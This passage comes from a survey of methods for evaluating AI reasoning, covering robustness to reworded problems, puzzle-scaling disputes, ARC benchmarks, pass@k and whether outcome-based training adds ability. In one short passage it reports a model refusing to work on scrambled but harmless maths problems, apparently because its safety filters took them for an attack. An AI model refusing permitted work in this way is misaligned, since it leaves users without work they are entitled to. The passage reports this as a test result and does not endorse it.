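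Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a system meets the strictest reliability standards. Showing fewer than one catastrophic error per billion hours would take about three billion hours without one, or more than 340,000 years of continuous operation. An agent that could make catastrophic mistakes needs protection that does not depend on its own success rate, such as a sound checker that blocks forbidden actions or a person who must approve anything irreversible.

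## Does the ability carry over to unfamiliar problems?

Even thousands of successful trials show only how a system performs on similar tasks. The buyer of a tax assistant also wants it to handle a reworded question, a taxpayer with eleven employers and a new law. Researchers test this generalisation by giving the system problems that differ slightly or greatly from familiar ones and checking whether it still performs well.

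### Changes that should not matter

Robustness means keeping a correct answer when a question changes in a way that should not matter, such as new names or a different word order. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 questions. After a tester rewords them, it solves 78 of those 90, plus three it had failed before. Its robustness is 78/90, or about 87%. The model has lost 12 correct answers, but its accuracy falls by only 9 points, from 90% to 81%, because it gained three new ones.

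Some of those 12 losses may be due to chance, so the tester should also repeat the unchanged questions. If the system repeats 85 of its 90 successes, chance accounts for 5 losses and the rewording for only about 7.

GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known early test of this kind, changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and the models of the time did worse on the new versions. Its conclusion that models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" still circulates, for example in *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), but the evidence for it comes from models that are now old.

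The best newer models lose less accuracy when a problem is presented in an unfamiliar way. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways without changing their content. For example, it reversed the letters of every word, mixed in a second problem word by word, or wrote the text in a zigzag. The prompt explained how to undo nearly every disguise. Average accuracy across the 13 disguises fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, which are both open-weight models.

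Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the text for an attack. A refusal is a failure for the user, but it isn't evidence about mathematical ability.

Failures to decode the text are also weak evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the words ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when the same words ran down and up the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the model must have had trouble reading the grid or used up its 32,000 tokens trying. To remove decoding from the test, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse as their work on earlier problems accumulated, while the leading closed models were less affected.

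A high score on the benchmark may still reflect contamination, because AIME problems are public and the disguised versions keep the original answers. GSM-Symbolic guards against this by changing the numbers in its problems.

Another solution is to generate the questions. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) describe n people standing in a line with n − 1 statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order. The model has to say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each question turns some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them again. Let R be the share of pairs in which both answers are right, D the share in which both are wrong, and U the share in which exactly one is right. Then

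R + D + U = 1, and average accuracy = R + U/2.

Jiang and Zhai count a pair as a success (R) only if the model answers both versions correctly. On 1,800 pairs, GPT-5-mini answered 1,260 of the original problems correctly but got 278 of those wrong when they were rewritten, a robustness of 78%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these losses, because another 314 answers changed from wrong to right, and the score rose from 70% on the original versions to 72% on the rewritten ones. A model that often guesses on yes-or-no questions will produce many such reversals.

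Wording also affected accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind". It answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right questions, although the correct answer to half of them was "no".

Jiang and Zhai then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on other relations and tested it on "in front of" and "behind". Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, brought it to 100% on the relations it practised but left its accuracy on the new one at 54% to 57%, barely better than guessing. A model can therefore master the cases it has practised with almost no transfer to a relation that works in exactly the same way. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new relation from 55.6% to 81.2%, but the two methods used different data and amounts of computing, so the experiment doesn't show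 which is better in general.

### The same rule at a larger size

The rule for a line of people stays the same however long the line is. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 answered more than 99% of questions correctly in both the original and rewritten versions for lines of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it answered 94% of the original versions correctly but only 65% of the rewritten ones. Jiang and Zhai caution that the longest questions also presented the statements differently, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

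The task also has a shortcut. The person at the front appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to answer the question. Failures therefore reflect difficulty finding and reading the right statement in a long text at least as much as difficulty chaining a thousand steps.

A system can fit familiar inputs closely without having learned the rule. Rocha and colleagues trained a small network on the function x² for values of x from −1 to 4, and its error never exceeded 0.27. But networks of this type continue in a straight line beyond their data. If the network kept the slope that the curve has at x = 4, it would give 64 for x = 10 instead of 100. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data.

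*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models would fail on larger versions of puzzles they could solve. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

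Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy soon fell to almost zero. Their reasoning traces became shorter around the same point, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues, most of them at Apple, suggested that the models might face "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

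Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was at fault. Listing each move takes about ten tokens, so 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the puzzle with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot all cross with a three-seat boat. *The Illusion of Thinking* had counted every failure on these impossible puzzles against the models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them in a later version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

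The token limit does not explain the other Hanoi failures. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen suggested that models cut long answers short, but that would not explain why they made an illegal move before stopping.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The same model reliably took 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat but did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this takes all 100 pairs across in 197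 crossings without splitting a pair.

Even a sudden collapse does not prove that a model lacks the rule, because a constant error rate per move can also produce one. If each move is independently correct with probability p, the model completes L moves with probability p^L. At p = 0.99, it solves the Tower of Hanoi with five disks 73% of the time, with eight disks 8% of the time, and with ten disks about three times in 100,000. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula, yet treats an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching.

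A constant error rate per move cannot fully explain these failures, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, although the rule for each move was the same. Shojaee and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words.

Utsho and colleagues tested six later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle exceeded a certain size, which varied by puzzle type, and longer reasoning traces did not reliably help. These models date from 2025, so we can infer little from the thresholds about the newest systems.

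A tester can separate a model's ability to apply a rule from its ability to keep track of a long solution by supplying the method and comparing two conditions, as *LEAD* (2026) does. In one, the model writes out the whole solution. In the other, it gets only the current position and makes a single move. A model that succeeds only at the single moves can apply the rule but fails to keep track of a long solution.

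Someone who only needs the puzzle solved is better off with a program, since a correct one applies the rule exactly at any puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so reproducing one is weak evidence of reasoning. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's experiment as a test of reasoning on new problems. But it also means that the original experiment tested whether models could carry out a familiar procedure step by step, which many users will never need.

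### New problems in theoretical physics

Researchers can avoid familiar puzzles by using questions from their own unpublished work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. As far as they knew, none of the answers was public. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

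One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the theory of how black holes release information, for a particular black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper covers a similar case in five dimensions. The solver has to adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking care at the endpoints, where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

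Five AI agents attempted every problem twice, once with web access and once without. They could write and run programs both times.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each with web access. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the experts, they found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. The one problem it did not solve was to find the differential equation behind a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question, so the failure may be due to the problem as much as to the agents.

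Some of the weaker agents' mistakes are clear failures to adapt a method to a new problem. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM found the paper on the five-dimensional case and used its formulas unchanged. On another problem, Opus similarly took the starting data from a published paper instead of using the data given in the prompt. It did not make that mistake without web access. A tax assistant would fail in the same way if it found last year's guidance and ignored the new law it had been given.

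The agents did about as well without web access, even on problems that depend on formulas from specialised papers, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature. The problems were new but could be solved with known methods, and Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" research problems. They chose such problems partly because experts would rather publish a major result than contribute it to a benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that it can apply known methods to new cases, which is what most calculations in physics require, but it does not show whether the model can invent a method.

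Each agent ran only once on each track, and 49 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked. The scoring covered only final answers, whereas experts read whole proofs in First Proof.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored only 9.1% on CritPt, an earlier benchmark of unpublished physics problems, according to The Decoder. The gap between that score and the results from Chandra and colleagues does not directly measure progress, because the problems and tools differ. They judge their own problems to be more advanced on average, and they cite recent work suggesting that some physics benchmarks grade answers inaccurately.

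### Rules that the solver has to infer

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test whether a solver can work out a rule from a few examples. He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it by building in knowledge or adding practice. If one person plays a new card game well after 10 rounds and another plays equally well only after 10,000, the first learned much faster. A fair test should therefore limit solvers' prior knowledge and practice, then measure how efficiently they learn something new.

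An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each before and after the same change, and the solver has to apply that change to a new grid. The change might be to cut out the part of the grid inside the largest rectangle. To control for prior knowledge, Chollet based the puzzles only on basic notions of objects, small numbers and geometry, which he considers close to innate in people. To control for practice, he kept 200 of the 1,000 original puzzles private.

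AI systems have largely solved the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on 100 unpublished puzzles soon after the 2024 ARC contest. No contest entry had scored high enough to win the main prize, but o3 used far more computing power than the contest allowed, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. That cost weakens the result by Chollet's standard, because he wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, came out in 2025, followed by ARC-AGI-3, which tests exploration in interactive games.

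ARC's control on prior knowledge is also imperfect. AI models normally receive an ARC grid as text, with a number for each colour (8 is light blue, for example). The numbers are meant to be arbitrary labels, but a model can look for patterns in them. Mitchell's group asked models to state the rule behind a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes. Gemini gave a rule based on numerical properties of the colour codes, which a person looking at the colours would not see. The rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid.

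In this experiment, models stated some unintended rules, including some that led to correct grids. Most of these unintended rules were about details of the grids, such as individual colours, rather than the puzzle's concept. Such a rule can work on one test grid and fail on the next, so accuracy on ARC may overstate how well a model will do on different puzzles about the same concept.

Accuracy can also understate ability. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they solved few, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid. Scoring the rule and the grid separately shows whether a model failed to find the rule or to apply it.

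### Controls from research on infants and animals

Mitchell argues that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study infants and animals, because they too have to test minds that may not work like an adult human's. She proposes six principles:

- Watch for the tendency to see human traits in whatever is being tested.
- Look for other explanations of a success, and design control experiments to test them.
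- Vary the test materials to check robustness and generalisation.
- Investigate the mechanism behind the performance.
- Distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it in a given test).
- Analyse errors, and publish negative results.

Her main example of a control experiment comes from research on infants. In a 2007 study, babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. But in 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, the babies preferred the hinderer, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, they showed no preference.

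The first group's lead researcher challenged that result in 2015, and in 2024 a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell takes no side on what babies understand, but she wants AI researchers to argue in the same way, by finding a cue that accompanied the right answer and rerunning the test with the cue moved. If the correct answer to a physics question is also the largest number, for example, the tester could write a version where it is the smallest.

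A 2023 study found that GPT-3 could match people on letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell later gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the models did substantially worse. The models are now old, but the design is still useful because the human results show that the new puzzles were not simply harder. The same comparison would be useful for scrambled AIME problems, since people may also make mistakes when copying text out of a grid.

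Distinguishing competence from performance helps to separate missing abilities from flawed tests. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a hidden toy, and he concluded that they do not know it still exists. Later researchers suggested that the babies may know but forget to search, or cannot yet coordinate the movements. Similarly, when Claude refuses to work on scrambled text, we cannot tell whether it could have solved the problem. The impossible River Crossing puzzles are a clearer case, because no level of ability could have produced a right answer.

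Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures into fundamental ones that come from a model's design, limits in particular domains, and instability under small changes. A tester has to rule out a faulty test before putting a failure in any of these groups. Almost any failure can be blamed on an obstacle that hides the model's ability, so that explanation needs a test too. If it is right, removing the obstacle should restore performance.

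On the questions about people in a line, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions only 79% of the time without written reasoning, but 99% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, for lines of up to 1,024 people. Most of its inconsistency therefore came from not being able to write out its reasoning. On the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time. Because the shorter requests removed the long answer that critics had blamed for failures, this is much better evidence of a missing ability, at least in that model. The agents that used five-dimensional formulas in four dimensions had no such obstacle, because the question specified the dimension and they had the tools to redo the calculation.

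## How well does the system search for solutions it does not already have?

When no rule gives the answer to a problem, a system has to try many possibilities until one works. Researchers call this exploration. A system helping a chemist look for a catalyst has to explore, whereas a tax assistant can work out the answer from the new law when the tax-free amount changes. Researchers also use the word for a change in the model itself. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts training as exploration when it makes correct but previously very unlikely solutions more likely, so that the model can solve more problems than before.

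Accuracy on a single attempt can favor the system that is worse at finding new solutions. Suppose one model finds a working catalyst in 2% of its attempts at any reaction. Another always succeeds on 10% of reactions and never on the rest, so its average accuracy is five times as high. If a chemist can test 100 independent candidates per reaction, the first model will find a catalyst for about 87% of the reactions, and the second for still only 10%.

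### Success in k attempts

The usual measure of exploration is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A tester could make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result would depend heavily on luck. It is better to make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of these attempts, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

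pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

Using the observed success rate directly would give 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. This estimate is too low on average, because underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The formula avoids this bias because each group of five is a fair sample of five attempts.

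The estimate becomes less precise when k is close to n. At k = n, a problem scores 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so one lucky attempt can determine the score. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 63% chance of counting as solved in a test with 256 attempts.

Guessing also becomes a problem at large k. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses will include the right answer 99% of the time. Even on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, 256 random guesses would succeed about 23% of the time, and a model's guesses are better than random.

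A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. A mathematician can check proofs automatically if the model writes them in Lean. But suppose a user has no way to check, and the model gives the right answer in 20% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%. A hundred attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but a majority vote will almost always choose the wrong one.

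### Does outcome-based training add ability?

Outcome-based training raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it lets the model solve new problems or only makes the model more likely to write solutions it could already find.

Yue and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with the same models after outcome-based training. The trained models did better on one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. The pattern held for several training algorithms, model families and kinds of task. They concluded that the training mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce. If so, developers who want a model to solve harder problems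 should put more effort into the base model.

One reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests there was no gain when the models were allowed many attempts per problem (large k).

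Wen and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They suspected that many of the base models' late successes were lucky guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If one of the two right answers in the earlier example came from faulty reasoning, c falls from 2 to 1 and the estimate falls from 0.778 to 0.5. By this measure, the trained model they tested still outscored its base model on AIME, even at large k. But a judge model decided whether the reasoning was correct, and judge models tend to accept faulty reasoning when the answer is right.

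Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, studied what he calls pass@k inversion, where training raises a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lowers its score when it gets many. He trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics three times, then had it attempt each test problem 256 times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

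| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| After ordinary training | 25.1 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| After training with protection for rare solutions | 29.0 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

The trained model led by 15 points with one attempt, but that lead was gone by 256 attempts. The table shows this much more clearly than it shows the trained model falling behind, because the final gap was only 0.8 points and the standard deviation between training runs was 0.7.

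Zhou's explanation starts from the small groups of attempts used in training. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. The model learns nothing from such a group because all eight rewards are equal. Training on other problems also changes the same parameters, which may make the rare solution even less likely.

To prevent this, Zhou had the base model attempt each training problem eight times. If all eight attempts failed, he replaced the usual training on that problem with a penalty for departing from the base model's behaviour. The results, in the last row of the table, show that the loss is avoidable. Stopping early also helped. In a single run, the model had the same one-attempt score after 300 steps as after 1,000, but a higher pass@256 (70.2% against 68.4%). So more training does not always widen the range of problems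 a model can solve, although it did in *ProRL*.

Zhou also reports that pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems that the base model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. This fits his explanation, but his supporting counts are hard to reconcile. He gives an average of 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 among all problems, which is impossible if both figures refer to the same test.

Huo and colleagues also found that pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not rise steadily during training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. They attribute this to an effect they call squeezing. Suppose a model writes solution A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and training halves the weight of B because it is wrong. If A and C share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities, A rises to 94.2% and C only to 1.05%, even if C is the better solution.

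The reward also does not favor a model that keeps more than one method. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model earns the same maximum reward whether it always writes one correct solution or spreads its attempts over all the correct solutions. Which method survives can then depend on chance. If five of eight attempts succeed with one method and one succeeds with another, the first method gets about five times as much reinforcement, so it will probably appear even more often in the next group of attempts.

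Lochab and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use of the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 73.2% pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 68.4% after ordinary training, while its accuracy on one attempt stayed at about 34%. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead added random noise to the model's parameters before each batch of training attempts, which raised average pass@256 from 74.7% to 79.5%.

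### Training agents that search

Mathematics problems give the model everything it needs at the start, but an agent can gather information as it works. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", an agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts help only by giving the agent more guesses. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k, T), the probability of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows at most T rounds of interaction.

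The researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 questions, one with outcome-based training and the other by imitating expert searches. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 300 test questions, with up to five searches per attempt where searching was possible. The table shows how many of the 100 questions of each type each model solved at least once.

| Question type | Base model | Outcome-based training | Imitation |
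|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the last type, outcome-based training let the agent solve five questions it had missed before, but it also missed one it had solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expands what the agent can do, but six changes are too few to support that. If training had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, since outcome-based training solved nine questions that imitation missed and missed only one that imitation solved.

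It is also hard to show that the base model could not solve the five extra questions. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail 64 attempts in a row more than half the time. Zhai and colleagues found that the training mainly made the model favour strategies it already had, and that it lowered the success rate on a single attempt from 36.3% to 33.5%. Their results are compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that the training makes existing solutions more likely, in this case likely enough to appear within 64 attempts.

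Part of the dispute is over what "can" means. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so a base model could in principle write any solution eventually. But a chemist or mathematician needs the solution to turn up within a practical number of attempts. By that standard, training that raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in a hundred has added an ability, even if it only made an already possible solution more likely.

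The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' description of ordinary outcome-based training on mathematics, at least for small models. Several changes to the training widened the range of problems a model could solve, so the evidence does not show that right-or-wrong rewards must narrow it. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, whereas today's leading systems also use tools and long searches. Even the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle the question, because doing so would require running the same search with the base model.

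### Measuring variety directly

A model with a low pass@k may be repeating one failed idea or trying many bad ones. Researchers distinguish the two by measuring how much the attempts differ. Bai and colleagues record the sequence of arithmetic operations in each attempt and calculate the share of sequences that are distinct. They also convert each attempt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the average similarity between attempts. By both measures, the model produced less varied attempts after ordinary outcome-based training than its base model did.

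In *Guided-RLVR*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of equations in an attempt that appear in no other attempt at the same problem. They trained a small controller to promote words such as "however" or "since" at points where the model was uncertain how to continue. With 128 attempts per problem, the share of unique equations was 0.16 with the controller and 0.13 after ordinary training. Their measure of differences in the text also rose from 0.60 to 0.70, but inserting different connecting words could raise that score without changing the mathematics.

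None of these measures identifies an idea. Suppose three solutions count the handshakes among ten people who all shake hands with each other:

- The first multiplies 10 people by 9 handshakes each, then halves the result because each handshake involves two people.
- The second makes the same argument but halves the 10 before multiplying by 9.
- The third notes that the first person shakes nine hands, the next adds eight, and so on. The formula for such a sum gives 9 × 10, divided by 2.

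If we count operation sequences, the first two are different and the first and third are the same, but a mathematician would say the opposite. ProofRank has a judge model name the technique, which comes closer to measuring what matters but depends on the judge.

Errors can also raise Yang and colleagues' variety score, because a miscalculated equation is unlikely to appear in another attempt. Lochab and colleagues avoid this by comparing only correct solutions. They still found that variety and success can move in opposite directions, so variety helps to explain a pass@k score but cannot replace it. A standard method that rewards randomness lowered the average share of unique expressions from 0.182 to 0.154, yet it slightly raised pass@64 for all three models they tested.

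### Learning from each attempt

In a pass@k test, the attempts are independent, so the model can't use a failed attempt to choose the next one, as a chemist does when testing catalysts. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests this kind of exploration with 135 small games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

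An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with humans. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, defines the human baseline for a level as the median number of actions among people who completed it. About 500 members of the public took part. The scoring formula divides this baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result, which The Decoder explains as a penalty for brute force. An agent that matches or beats the baseline gets full marks. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 200 scores 1%.

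ARC Prize counts actions to measure how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy. The count excludes thinking, so an agent can reason at length between moves without losing points. The human baseline excludes people who never finished the level.

The table shows that scores on games ARC Prize does not publish rose from almost zero to the maximum within nine months. Under the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses the developer's own software, which lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

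| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

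For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded games by the two models, which both scored below 0.5%. The models often identified an action's local effect correctly but drew wrong conclusions about the whole game from it. They also abandoned correct guesses or held on to wrong ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented for each game.

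Memory makes such a large difference because an agent that forgets what it has tried cannot learn from it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model. Some of the gain came from taking every game that scored below 80, rerunning it at a higher reasoning setting, and keeping the better result.

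Good exploration no longer requires a leading closed model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-weight model that ran for nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access. The agent tests each guess about the rules with a few actions, then records whether it was confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

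The standard setup compares companies more fairly because every model gets the same software. The other setup, which lets the model keep its reasoning, seems closer to how humans play, since they remember their earlier moves without writing them down. The rise in score from 62.7% to 99.9% when the model can keep its reasoning is better evidence about its memory than about its ability to explore.

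### Choosing experiments

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a goal that its designers know can be reached. Research problems often have neither, and a badly chosen experiment can waste weeks. A tester could measure how well a model chooses experiments by giving it and several experts the same open-ended problem in AI research. Each would design experiments and interpret the results, but the same coding agent would run everyone's experiments so that programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

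The tester would then compare how much computing each used to reach the same result. If the best expert's experiments took 40 hours of computing and the model's took 20, the model would be twice as efficient.

A good result in AI research might not carry over to chemistry. AI experiments run on a computer and usually return a number, while a chemist has to make a substance and may not know why the experiment failed. If the tester supplies the problem, the test also cannot show whether the model would choose a worthwhile problem itself.

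### Is the discovery new?

A system can explore well and still find only what people already know. ARC-AGI-3 cannot test whether a system can discover something new to people, because people designed every rule in it. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas.

Bai and colleagues looked for methods that were new to the model. With help from Gemini, they examined solutions to AIME 2024 problems that the base model had failed 300 times and the trained model had solved at least once. The successful solutions typically used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's attempts. This is better evidence of exploration than a higher pass@k, although a base model that fails 300 times could still have a success rate of about 1%. The solutions were not new to mathematics, since AIME 2024 is a public contest.

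Showing that a result is new to a whole field requires searching the literature. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025), the mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

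Finding those papers was useful, and the site's own curator had not managed to do it. But the announcement described a successful literature search as a success at solving problems. Checking where each solution came from would have revealed the difference. Before announcing a claimed discovery, evaluators can also have a model search for earlier versions of it, including versions that use different terms.

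A system without web access can still copy a solution from its training data. Unpublished problems, like those in First Proof, make this much less likely, but a system can still take its method from an earlier paper, as three systems did when they adapted Schwartz's published proof. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether the answer is new and whether the method is new.

Nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists, but evaluators can report which databases and specialists they consulted and which sources the model could access, so that others know where to look next.

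## Can one system meet all these aims, and at what cost?

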